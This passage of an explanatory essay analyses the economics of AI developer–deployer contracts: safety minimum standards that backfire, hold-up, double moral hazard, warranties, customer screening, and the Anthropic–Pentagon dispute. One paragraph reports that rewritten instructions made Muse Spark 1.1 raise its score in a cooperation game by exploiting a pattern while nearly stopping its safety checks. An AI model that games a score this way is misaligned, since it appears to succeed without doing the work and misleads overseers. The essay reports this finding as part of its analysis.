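Suppose a regulator now requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49 and holds only the deployer responsible for meeting it. The companies already reach 0.5 without any rule, so one might expect nothing to change.

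The developer stops investing. The deployer then has to add the whole 0.49, which costs 0.49² = 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still gains 0.0049 and stays in the market. The developer's revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its investment cost of 0.0625, so its gain rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues call it *backfiring* when a rule leaves the final product less safe than it would have been with no rule.

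Without the rule, investing nothing would have halved the developer's revenue, because the deployer would still have added only 0.25. The rule makes the deployer cover any shortfall in the developer's investment, so the developer can free-ride on the deployer's work. Fast Company Middle East reports Laufer's comparison of such a rule to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may relax their own controls because they know that someone will check later.

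A weaker floor can reduce safety by more than the drop from 0.5 to 0.49. With equal revenue shares, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved by stopping. The harmful range widens with the developer's share. It runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets 80%.

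Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor on the deployer backfires in every game of this form in which each company gets some of the revenue. Their proof considers a floor slightly below the safety level the companies would reach on their own. If the developer cuts back until the product only just meets this floor, it loses almost no revenue but saves substantially on costs. They expect nearly the same proof to work for costs that rise with a higher power than the square.

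The problem can remain even if the companies agree on a different split once they know about the rule. If they choose the split that gives them the largest total gain under a floor of 0.49, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245 and the deployer adds another 0.245, so safety is still 0.49. Backfiring also occurred in simulations of 49,686 games with three different bargaining rules.

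### Rules as commitments

The table shows what happens under five sets of rules when the companies share revenue equally and all costs are 1.

| Minimum standard | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's gain | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
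| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone raises safety, but the developer then invests only enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and takes the whole gain for itself. A rule for the developer alone also raises safety, and it cannot backfire because the deployer still adds its usual 0.25.

With floors of 0.5 and 1, both companies are better off than with no rules, and they reach the efficient outcome. Taking away choices helps them here because an agreement to invest the same amounts would fail without enforcement. If the developer invested its 0.5, the deployer would gain 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.313 by adding only 0.25. A broken promise would leave the developer with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. The developer foresees this and goes back to investing 0.25. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma,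 a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

A rule that binds both companies therefore serves as a commitment, letting the developer invest more because it knows the deployer has to follow. A private contract could achieve the same result if a court could verify both companies' work. Laufer and colleagues note that their floors act as a more flexible contract than a fixed revenue share, and that other contracts might also do better.

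A second theorem shows that this benefit exists for any split that gives each company something. For some small ε, both companies gain from a floor ε above the developer's usual level and a floor 2ε above the usual final level. With the numbers in the table, each company's extra gain is 0.5ε − ε², which is largest at ε = 0.25, where the floors are 0.5 and 1. The extra gain falls to zero if the floors rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and the companies abandon the product if the floors rise beyond 1 and 2.

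However, setting a floor for each company is not enough. If the deployer's floor is 0.49 and the developer's is 0.1, the developer cuts its investment to 0.1 and the rules still backfire. The developer's floor has to be about 0.24, close to what it would have invested anyway, so that it no longer benefits from cutting back.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of commitment may help explain why AI companies sometimes call for regulation. These companies may also simply want rules that bind someone else. In the table, the developer gains most from a strict rule that binds only the deployer, and the deployer gains most from a rule that binds only the developer.

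### Safety alongside performance

A product also has to be useful, and customers may care more about that than about safety. In the fuller version of the model, each company chooses how much to invest in both performance and safety. Work on one can make the other cheaper, or it can get in the way. For each company, let *c*ₓ measure this interaction, with a positive value meaning that each kind of work makes the other more expensive. Let *c*ₚ and *c*ₛ be the costs of performance and safety, and *r*ₚ and *r*ₛ the revenue they bring in. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires whenever both companies satisfy

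*c*ₓ < min( √(*c*ₚ*c*ₛ), *c*ₚ*r*ₛ/*r*ₚ, *c*ₛ*r*ₚ/*r*ₛ ).

If all the other values are 1, this means *c*ₓ must be less than 1. That is, performance and safety must not interfere with each other so badly that a company would prefer to invest in only one of them. If the companies would invest nothing in safety when there is no rule, no rule could make safety worse.

The theorem about rules that help both companies needs a stricter condition in which *c*ₓ is also not too far below zero. When safety work and performance work strongly support each other, the market may already encourage enough of both, and raising the floors slightly may not benefit the companies further.

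In the model, safety is a single quantity, and each company can only add to it. Both assumptions are doubtful. The researchers cite studies in which fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular use, weakened a model's safeguards. Laufer's essay also points out that the company that makes the medical software cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. If the developer stops looking for these weaknesses, extra clinical testing may bring the product formally up to the standard without removing them.

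### Hold-up

Laufer and colleagues' model fixes the revenue split before anyone invests. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates the fee afterwards, which creates a separate problem.

In the earlier worked example, the safety work costs the developer 2 and saves the deployer 4 on average. Suppose the deployer can see whether the developer did the work, but the two agree on a price only afterwards and split the gain from trade equally. The model is worth 5 to the deployer with the work and 1 without it. The developer has already spent the 2, so the expense does not affect the negotiation. The price is 2.5 with the work and 0.5 without it. The work therefore raises the price by 2, exactly what it costs. If it cost 2.1, the developer would skip it, although it would still save the deployer nearly twice as much.

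Economists call this *hold-up*. One party pays for an investment before the two have agreed on terms, and the other then bargains for part of the return without having shared the cost. The investor foresees this and invests too little. Unlike moral hazard, hold-up can occur even when the deployer sees everything, as in this example. The companies could avoid hold-up by signing an enforceable contract before the developer invests.

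Bargaining power matters here, unlike in the basic problem of hidden effort. If the developer has bargaining power φ, meaning that it gets this fraction of the gain, it does the work when

φ × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *c*, or here φ × 4 ≥ 2.

*Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) notes that hold-up disappears if the seller has all the bargaining power. In the example, the price would then be 5 with the safety work and 1 without it, so the developer would collect the whole saving of 4.

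*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) studies the same problem for companies that build applications on a platform for AI agents. The platform can encourage them to invest by committing to its fees in advance or by giving them more bargaining power. But even companies that keep the whole direct return invest too little when their work also benefits others on the platform.

More customers can also strengthen the developer's incentive to invest in safety. If two identical deployers use the same model, the safety work raises the price each pays by 2, so the developer earns 4 more in total. Extra customers made no difference under a flat price only because the deployers had agreed to that price without seeing the work.

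### Many deployers and one developer

Tsoy's model has *m* competing deployers. Each uses the developer's model to lower its production costs, but also bears the cost of accidents. The developer and the deployers reduce accidents by collecting examples for safety training. If the developer has collected *n* examples and a deployer adds *k* of its own, the deployer's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

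Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the accident problem, and β measures how quickly more training reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's examples are less relevant to any one deployer than the deployer's own. The count *n* starts at 1 to represent the model's safety before any extra training.

The deployer's best response is

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ), with *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

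In this formula, λ is the deployer's cost per example, and *A* measures how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its production costs. The deployer has a target, *k*ₘ, and collects only enough to make up the shortfall left by the developer. If the target is 100 and the developer's examples are worth 30 to the deployer, it collects 70, and if they are worth 60, it collects 40. The deployer in Tsoy's model therefore cuts back one for one, whereas in Laufer's model it adds the same amount whatever the developer does.

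More work by the developer therefore doesn't make the product safer until the developer alone exceeds the target. What it does is save the deployers money, and the developer recovers part of that saving through higher fees. If the developer gets a fraction σ of the saving and pays λₚ per example, it collects

*n* = (*m*σρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

examples, provided that the deployers still collect some of their own. The best number for the industry as a whole comes from the same formula with σ = 1. Since σ is less than 1, the developer underinvests.

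Suppose fifty deployers each have a target of 100, ρ is 0.5, and an example costs everyone the same. The industry would be best off if the developer collected 625 examples, which would be worth 25 of its own to each deployer. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, σ is 0.5 and the developer collects only 156, worth 12.5 to each. The product is equally safe in both cases because every deployer tops up to 100. But compared with the best case, the deployers together collect 625 more examples, while the developer collects only 469 fewer.

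The deployers would all gain by paying the developer to do more safety work. But each negotiates separately, and the fee one deployer agrees to pay does not reward the developer for what the others save. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem.

With many more deployers, the developer may do so much safety work that the deployers collect nothing themselves. In the example, this would take about 400 deployers if their target stayed the same. The developer's work then determines the safety of every product. It may be too little to maximize the industry's profit, or too much, because competition pushes safety up. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Taking customers benefits the agency but not the industry, so deployers generally aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's profit. If fifty deployers sell close substitutes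 (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, their target is almost six times the profit-maximizing level for the industry.

### Token fees and subscriptions

Tsoy finds that charging a subscription instead of a token fee leads the developer to invest more in safety. With a subscription, the deployer pays the cost of running the model plus a fixed sum, while with a token fee it pays the developer a margin on every unit of use.

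A token fee makes each additional sale more expensive for the deployer, which then produces less and loses business to its rivals. The fee therefore costs the deployer more than the developer receives, whereas a subscription costs it exactly what the developer receives. With fifty deployers and the same degree of substitution as above, each dollar of margin that the developer collects through token fees costs the deployer about $1.63. Because of this loss, the developer gets a smaller part of the saving from its safety work. In the example, σ falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the developer collects about 58 examples instead of 156.

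Earlier results about payment for quality differ from Tsoy's because the deployer in those cases wanted to reward a choice it could not see. In Tsoy's model, the developer finishes its safety work before the fee is set, so the fee only has to divide the gain with as little waste as possible.

According to Tsoy, competition between developers lowers their fees but does not change how much they invest in safety. A rival offer gives the deployer a better alternative, which lowers the fee whether or not the developer collected one more example. The argument holds only if deployers cannot switch developers freely, because otherwise competition would drive the developers' profits to zero.

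### Why only one model shows backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the deployers has no effect if it is below their target. In the case with a target of 100, a standard of 90 changes nothing. A standard of 120 makes each deployer collect another 20 examples, while the developer still collects 156. In other cases the developer collects more than before, but it never collects less.

A standard for the developer does not reduce safety either, but it may not increase it. If a regulator required the developer to collect 625 examples, each deployer would still stop at 100. The companies would save money, but customers would be no safer. The standard would improve safety only if it pushed the developer's contribution above the deployers' target. Very strict standards of either kind could lead deployers to stop using the model or the developer to leave the market.

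Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to Laufer's quadratic costs and to the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Quadratic costs alone do not cause backfiring, though. Suppose all costs and revenues are 1, as in Laufer's example, but the companies agree on a fixed fee after the developer has invested and split the remaining gain equally. The deployer keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5. The developer invests 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.75.

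If the deployer faces a floor of 0.74 and the developer invests nothing, the deployer would have to add all 0.74, at a cost of 0.55. That would reduce the gain left to share from 0.5 to 0.19, and the developer's fee from 0.25 to less than 0.1. The developer would save only 0.06 by not investing, so it keeps investing. With a floor of 0.9, it would raise its investment to 0.3.

The timing of the deal affects who pays for the safety work that the developer leaves undone. If the companies agree on a revenue share in advance, the developer's income depends on the final level of safety but not on what the deployer spent to reach it. If they negotiate after the developer has invested, a deployer that still has a lot of work to do will pay less for the model. Late bargaining therefore makes the developer bear some of the cost of the work it leaves undone, although it also causes hold-up.

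Real agreements may lie somewhere in between, because a share of revenue is not always fixed in practice. *Going Headless?* (2026) describes specialized AI companies that adapt their products to a single platform's tools and identity system. The platform can then change what the agreed percentage is worth without changing the percentage itself, for instance through refund rules or the amount of traffic it sends. If a developer has this kind of power over its deployers, the two sides may end up bargaining over the gains after all. In that case the deployers, rather than the developer, are exposed to hold-up, because they have already invested.

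Neither model measures real companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law" and does not show policymakers which legal instrument to use. Its safety levels have no unit, so nobody can say whether an actual standard corresponds to 0.3 or 0.49. Tsoy bases the cost formula on research into how AI systems improve with more data, but assumes that all deployers are alike, that the AI model changes their costs only slightly, and that accidents are minor, so the results do not cover catastrophic risks. Both models assume that a regulator can enforce its standards perfectly, which in practice would take reliable audits. Neither shows whether liability for accidents would work better than a minimum standard.

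Based on these models, backfiring is more likely where the developer earns a percentage of the deployer's sales that the two agreed on before the safety work, and where only the deployer has to meet a standard. It is less likely where deployers inspect a finished AI model and then negotiate its price.

### When the deployer cannot see the investment

In both models, the deployer sees the developer's investment, but in practice it often cannot. Without a minimum standard, being unable to see the investment makes no difference in Laufer's example. The deployer adds 0.25 whatever the developer invests, and the developer still invests 0.25 because it gets half of the revenue that its work brings in.

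A revenue share encourages the developer to invest in safety only if revenue depends on how safe the product actually is. If customers, like the deployer, cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they will pay the same for both, and a revenue share will give the developer no more reason to invest than a flat price would.

With a floor of 0.49, the deployer needs to know the developer's level to decide how much to add, and it has to guess if it can't see that level. A deployer that knows the developer's costs and share of the revenue can work out that the developer's best choice is 0.25, whatever the deployer adds. It therefore adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5, so the rule no longer backfires. The developer could shift its work to the deployer only because the deployer saw the gap and filled it. When the work is hidden, cutting back lowers both the product's final safety and the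 developer's own revenue.

But the deployer's guess may be wrong. If safety work costs this developer twice as much as the deployer believes, the developer invests only 0.125, the product reaches 0.375, and the deployer unknowingly breaks the rule. The deployer would have to add the full 0.49 itself to be certain of complying. If the developer had invested 0.25, much of the deployer's work would be unnecessary, and the deployer would gain 0.13 instead of 0.1875.

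Checking the model first can make the deployer worse off. If the developer expects the deployer to check and then fill any gap in safety, the game is the same as when the investment was visible. The developer invests nothing, and the deployer's gain falls to 0.005. The deployer therefore also needs a way to hold the developer accountable for what the check reveals, such as a price that depends on the result or a minimum standard for the developer.

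Hidden investment weakens incentives more in Tsoy's model. Suppose the companies agree on a subscription after the developer has done its safety work, but the deployers cannot see how much it did. The fee then depends only on what they expect. Collecting more examples would cost the developer money without raising the fee, so it collects none. Deployers that foresee this collect 99 examples each instead of 87.5, which keeps their products as safe as before but costs the industry more. If deployers wrongly expect the developer to have collected its usual 156, they stop at 87.5 and end up with 88.5 instead of 100.

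## Contracts when the deployer's conduct is hidden too

Often the developer cannot see the deployer's safety work either, so after a failure each company can plausibly blame the other. Economists call this *double moral hazard*. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) analyzes it for ordinary products, whose performance depends on what both the seller and the buyer do. Double moral hazard complicates payment by results, because a penalty that makes the developer more careful also compensates the deployer for failures, and so gives the deployer less reason to prevent them.

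### Why no division of the losses works

In the worked example, a failure costs the deployer 20, and the developer can spend 2 a year to lower the chance of one from 25% to 5%. Now suppose the deployer can spend 0.3 a year checking the model's outputs, and that these checks catch 40% of failures before they do any harm.

| Who takes care | Chance of a harmful failure | Average loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
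|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Only the developer | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the deployer | 15% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Neither | 25% | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The total cost is lowest when both companies take care. The deployment is worth 6 before these costs, so the companies then share a gain of 3.1.

Suppose the contract makes the developer pay a share *s* of the loss from every harmful failure. If the deployer is checking, the developer's work reduces the average loss from 3 to 0.6, so the developer does it if

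*s* × 2.4 ≥ 2, which means *s* ≥ 83%.

If the developer is doing its work, the deployer's checks reduce the average loss from 1 to 0.6, so the deployer checks if

(1 − *s*) × 0.4 ≥ 0.3, which means 1 − *s* ≥ 75%.

The contract would have to assign 158% of the losses to satisfy both conditions. As before, changing the price of the model makes no difference.

If the developer pays more than 83% of the losses, it does the safety work and the deployer doesn't check. If the developer pays less than half, it skips the work and the deployer checks. Between those shares, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A developer that expects checks gains less from safety work, because the checks would catch some of the failures that the work prevents.

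If the companies only split losses, they do best when the developer pays nearly all of them, which costs the companies only 0.1 more than the ideal. They might reasonably decide that saving 0.1 doesn't justify a cleverer contract. The deployer's customers might disagree, since they would face a harmful failure in 5% of years instead of 3%.

### Holmström's result on teams

Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem arises generally when partners share a joint result. Suppose *n* partners each choose how hard to work, and everyone can see their total output, *x*, but not who contributed what. A sharing rule pays partner *i* an amount *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the payments always add up to *x*. Under Holmström's assumptions, no such rule makes all the partners choose the efficient level of effort.

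*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) starts with a short version of the argument. A partner's effort is efficient when a little more of it would cost the partner exactly as much as it adds to output. But the partner receives only a fraction, *s*ᵢ′, of each dollar it adds, so it will work up to the efficient point only if *s*ᵢ′ = 1. This cannot hold for every partner at once, because each added dollar can be paid out only once.

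Border calls this a "fake proof" because it leaves out rules under which pay jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof starts from an output slightly below the efficient one. Any partner could have caused the shortfall, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay enough to deter each of them. With ten similar partners, the cuts would have to total about ten times the missing output, but if the partners always divide exactly what they produce, the cuts can total only the missing output.

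The theorem assumes that partners can adjust their effort in small steps and that luck does not affect the result. In the worked example, each company has a yes-or-no choice, so a workable split can exist. If checks cost 0.05 instead of 0.3, the deployer would check as long as it bore at least 12.5% of the losses, and a contract that assigned 85% of the losses to the developer would satisfy both companies. The split fails when each company's care costs a large part of what it saves.

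Language models give some evidence of how decision-makers behave in this position. In the full version of Malenfant's game, two agents each decide whether to pay to uncover a hazard facing the other. Checking benefits the pair as long as a check costs less than 0.30, but above 0.15 each agent does better to skip its own check and benefit from its partner's. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 46% of the time, but at 0.40 those rates fell to 4% and 13%. Fable 5 had almost stopped checking at 0.15, although it kept checking against its own interest when its partner's behaviour was fixed. Sol and Opus therefore cooperated at higher costs than self-interest predicts, but a company's managers may not behave like either model.

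Malenfant also found a problem with rewarding the joint result. After an automated method rewrote the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's score, the pair's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases that Muse Spark checked fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited a pattern that showed which option was usually unsafe. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one test and to zero in another. Two companies that share a bonus for a failure-free year could similarly collect it without doing the checks until conditions changed.

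### Payments to an outsider

Holmström's solution is to let money leave the partnership. Border's example is a rule that pays each partner a fixed bonus, larger than the cost of its effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. A partner that slacks then loses its whole bonus. The rule works only if the partners actually give up the output after a shortfall.

In the worked example, the developer could pay 16.7 after a harmful failure, with only 5 going to the deployer and 11.7 to a third party. Both take care because the deployer still bears 15, or 75%, of its own loss, and the developer's payment equals 83% of the loss.

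The third party would collect 0.35 a year on average, because a harmful failure still happens in 3% of years. If the companies destroyed this money, they would lose more than the 0.1 they gain from better care. They should instead sell the claim to the third party in advance, for about 0.35 a year.

Such a third party profits from failures, so it must have no way to cause them. The two companies also have a reason to hide a failure from it and share the 11.7. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, prove that fines paid to a third party can still achieve the efficient outcome when the parties can renegotiate. The result also holds if the third party is corrupt, provided that all three parties together can use the same kinds of contract as any two of them conspiring against the other. In practice, the third party also has to learn that a failure happened, and the two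 companies are usually the first to know.

An outsider that benefits from success could instead offer a prize. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) studies teams working on a task whose completion anyone can verify, where the beneficiary can fund a fixed bounty for finishing on time. For the two companies in the example, prizes for a year without a harmful failure would have to total 11.7 to supply the missing incentive. The outsider would pay them in 97% of years, at an average cost of 11.3 a year. Unless the companies pay to take part, that is far more than the extra safety is worth.

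Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that group penalties like Holmström's do not generally work when the partners dislike risk. A "massacre" contract can work for such partners without an outsider. When the result is bad, it punishes every partner but one and gives the money to the one that escapes. With two companies, a lottery would decide which one pays the other after a failure. The threat works because the partners fear the lottery, but a company that fears it enough may refuse to sign.

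A third partner can sometimes replace the outsider. *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller 1997) models a partnership in which one partner sees what another did and can report on it. With three or more partners, such a report is enough to achieve the efficient outcome, even if no money leaves the partnership and each partner's losses are limited. With only two, it generally isn't, because any penalty the accused pays goes to the accuser. A deployer that had skipped its own checks could therefore blame the developer and collect the payment.

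Many AI services do involve a third company, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model and may see which safety filters are running. But in Miller's model a poor result proves that somebody fell short, whereas in the worked example a failure can happen even if everyone was careful.

### Counting the failures that the deployer catches

The teams result assumes that the partners can see only their joint outcome. If the deployer can prove which failures its checks caught, the contract can do better. Suppose the developer pays the deployer 10 for every failure, whether or not the deployer caught it in time. Like the earlier penalty of 10, this payment makes the developer's work just worth its cost, whether or not the deployer checks.

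The deployer also has a reason to check. It receives 10 for a failure whether or not it catches it, but it avoids the loss of 20 only if it does. With a careful developer, the checks catch failures in 2% of years, so they save 0.4 a year on average and cost 0.3. Both companies take care, and no money goes to an outsider.

The deployer earns 10 from every harmless failure it reports under this contract, so it might invent failures, or provoke the model with questions that no customer would ask until it gives a bad answer. The contract therefore has to define what counts as a failure, and the developer needs access to records that the deployer may not want to show.

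### Warranties

A warranty is a simpler contract under which the developer covers a share of the deployer's losses, and neither company needs to see the other's work. Cooper and Ross use double moral hazard to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a buyer's loss. They argue that full cover would leave the buyer with no reason to be careful.

How much a warranty should cover depends on who can do more to prevent failures. Suppose that both companies can adjust their care in small steps. The developer can reduce the average loss by *a* at a cost of *a*²/4, and the deployer can reduce it by *b* at a cost of *b*². If the warranty covers a share *s* of the losses, they choose

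*a* = 2*s* and *b* = (1 − *s*)/2.

The same incentive produces four times as much from the developer as from the deployer, and the best level of cover is four fifths. It yields a joint gain of 1.05, compared with 1 under a full warranty and 0.25 with no warranty. If both companies took the efficient amount of care, they would gain 1.25. The best partial warranty is therefore only slightly better than a full one, and it still leaves both companies less careful than they should be.

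Warranty coverage usually shrinks as a product ages and ends long before the product wears out. Cooper and Ross (1988) ask why in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*. They find that under certain conditions a two-period warranty can achieve the fully efficient outcome.

The date of a failure may be useful evidence about who caused it. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice in its first week, the model was probably at fault. If it starts doing so in the second year, the deployer may have changed the chatbot's instructions. But the date is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a product that doesn't change after it is sold, because a developer that updates its model every few months keeps introducing new faults.

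### Options that use the order of moves

The developer usually finishes much of its work before the deployer starts, so the deployer may learn something about that work first. Under a simple split of the losses, this knowledge can make things worse. If the developer pays 60% of the losses and knows that the deployer will see its work, it skips the work because the deployer will respond to the omission by checking. An option gives the deployer a better response.

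Demski and Sappington proposed a *buyout agreement* in 1991. In the worked example, the deployer pays a fixed fee for the model, looks at the developer's work, and can then sell the whole deployment to the developer for 5. If the developer did the work, the deployment is worth 6 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 5.1 to the deployer. The deployer therefore keeps it, and checks the outputs because it now bears every loss. If the developer skipped the work, the deployment is worth only 2.7 to the deployer, so the deployer sells. The developer then pays 5 for something worth at most 2.7, losing at least 2.3, which is more than the 2 it saved by skipping the work.

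Any sale price between 4.7 and 5.1 has this effect. The deployer doesn't have to prove anything in court, because it only has to decide whether to sell. But the developer must be able to pay and to take over the deployment. A company that trains models can perhaps run a travel chatbot, but it may not be allowed to run a bank's lending service.

Under Nöldeke and Schmidt's *option to own*, from 1998, the developer owns the service at first, and the deployer has the right to buy it for 5 after seeing the developer's work. The deployer buys only if the developer did the work. A developer that did the work ends up with 5 − 2 = 3, while one that didn't keeps a service worth at most 2.7. After the sale, the deployer bears all the losses, so it checks. The two can divide the gain of 3.1 however they like through an advance payment from the developer to the deployer.

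A similar contract, a trial period with a right to buy at a set price, is weaker if the developer cannot use the service itself. The deployer can let the right lapse and then bargain for a lower price, which is a form of hold-up. If the two split the value equally, the deployer pays 2.55 for a model with the safety work and 1.35 for one without it. The work then raises the developer's income by only 1.2 but costs 2, so the developer has no financial reason to do it.

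Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, studies Holmström's problem with partners who act one after another. Each later partner learns something about what the earlier ones did but cannot prove it. Strausz finds a sharing rule that produces efficient effort even though the partners always divide exactly what they produce. The rule doesn't require unlimited penalties or formal reports, and it still works when partners can renegotiate, commit sabotage or collude.

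For example, suppose a full product is worth 10 and a basic one is worth 6. The developer's part of the work costs it 2. Completing the full product costs the deployer 1 if the developer did its part and 4 if it didn't, while the basic product costs the deployer nothing. The contract pays the developer 4 of the 10 for a full product and 1.5 of the 6 for a basic one.

If the developer did its part, the deployer gains 5 from completing the full product and 4.5 from stopping at the basic one, so it completes the full product. If the developer skipped its part, the deployer would gain only 2 from the full product, so it stops at the basic one and gains 4.5. The developer therefore earns 4 − 2 = 2 by working and 1.5 by skipping. The deployer never has to accuse the developer of skipping, because stopping at the basic product is then the deployer's best choice and also reduces what the developer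 earns.

These three remedies fail if the deployer learns nothing about the developer's effort. Under a buyout agreement, a deployer that trusted the developer would keep the deployment, so the developer could skip the work undetected. A deployer that expected the worst would sell even if the developer had been diligent. Strausz's rule is less fragile because it works with incomplete information, but it still needs some. These remedies therefore suit a deployer that can recognize poor safety work but couldn't prove it to a judge. If all the work took place during training, out of the deployer's sight, the deployer must rely on contracts that depend on failures.

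### Screening and monitoring deployers

A deployer can also hide what it uses the model for. A firm that says it tests its clients' computer security may be breaking into other people's systems. The harm from such use falls mostly on outsiders and on the developer's reputation, so making the deployer bear its own losses doesn't discourage the misuse. Developers instead try to keep out customers who are likely to misuse the model, which economists call *screening*, and to monitor the customers they accept.

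A usage policy is the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses. It is a promise about conduct that the developer mostly cannot see, so by itself it has no more force than a developer's promise to test its model. The right to cut off service gives it some. Suppose that a forbidden use is worth *g* to the deployer, that the developer detects it with probability *m*, and that losing the service would cost the deployer *K*. The deployer obeys the policy if

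*m* × *K* ≥ *g*.

If both companies in the worked example take care and share the gain equally, the service is worth 1.55 a year to the deployer. If the forbidden use is worth 1, the developer has to detect it at least 65% of the time for the threat of cutting off service to deter it. But if the deployer could switch to a rival's model at a cost of only 0.5, the threat would fail even with perfect detection. Cutting off service is therefore a strong deterrent only when the developer's model is hard to replace. Honest deployers also worry about being cut off, since they may have built a whole product around the model. They have good reason to ask for notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem.

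Identity checks act earlier, by making it harder for a banned customer to return under another name and easier to hold a customer responsible. They also cost money and drive away some honest customers. Suppose an honest customer brings the developer a profit of 0.5, a malicious one costs it 20, and a check costs 0.05 per applicant. Suppose also that the check turns away 75% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones.

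| Malicious applicants | Profit per 100 applicants without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 9.0 | 31.6 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 45.9 | 41.4 |

The check saves the developer more than it costs in the first case and loses money in the second, which is a reason to offer different tiers of access. A developer can let almost anyone use a writing assistant, but limit the ability to find software flaws to customers who have proved their identity and explained why they need it. These requirements also discourage some people planning crimes from applying, because having their name on file is riskier for them than for other customers. However, the calculation counts only the developer's losses, so the developer will check too few customers if outsiders suffer most of the harm.

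An identity check cannot establish what a customer will do later. A verified company may employ someone dishonest, change its business or resell access without permission. The developer depends on monitoring to detect this, but privacy terms can restrict it. A hospital's requests contain patient records and a software firm's contain its source code, so these customers want limits on what the developer stores and who may read it. Some prefer to run the model on computers the developer cannot monitor.

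These limits lower *m*. If they reduce the chance of detection from 80% to 30%, the expected loss from breaking the rules falls from 1.24 to 0.47, and a forbidden use worth 1 becomes profitable. But the deployer has good reason to insist on them, because it cannot see what the developer does with its data. One compromise is to let software scan the requests and store only the suspicious ones. This protects most of the customer's data, but it can miss a project that the deployer has split into many innocent-looking requests, which only a longer record would reveal.

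### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes how the two sides later failed to agree on what the department could do with the models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

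The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two separate legal grounds.

The courts reached opposite conclusions. In late August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

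On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, rejecting Anthropic's argument that it was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk; Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court as finding "ample support" for the label. Anthropic said that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

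The two proposed terms differ in who would decide what the model may do. Under "all lawful purposes", the law sets the limits, and the department's own lawyers apply them first. Anthropic's terms would have added two more limits. These would have been difficult to enforce, because a supplier has little chance of observing secret military work and would have had to rely largely on the department's assurances. A supplier's limits also create a risk for the department, which could lose a model it has built into its systems and depends on if the two sides disagree over a borderline use.

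In the simple model of a usage policy, the developer disciplines the deployer by threatening to cut off service. In this case the deployer excluded the developer, and the restrictions also cover contractors, so they threaten more of Anthropic's business than the original contract alone. A developer that wants to limit what a very large customer does with its model has to weigh that risk, and a smaller company might have given in.

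## Signals and disclosure of safety before a contract

Contract incentives cannot change the safety work already done on a finished model, so a deployer choosing between finished models faces adverse selection. Careful developers want to show that their models are safer, but careless developers have an incentive to offer the same evidence.

### The market for lemons

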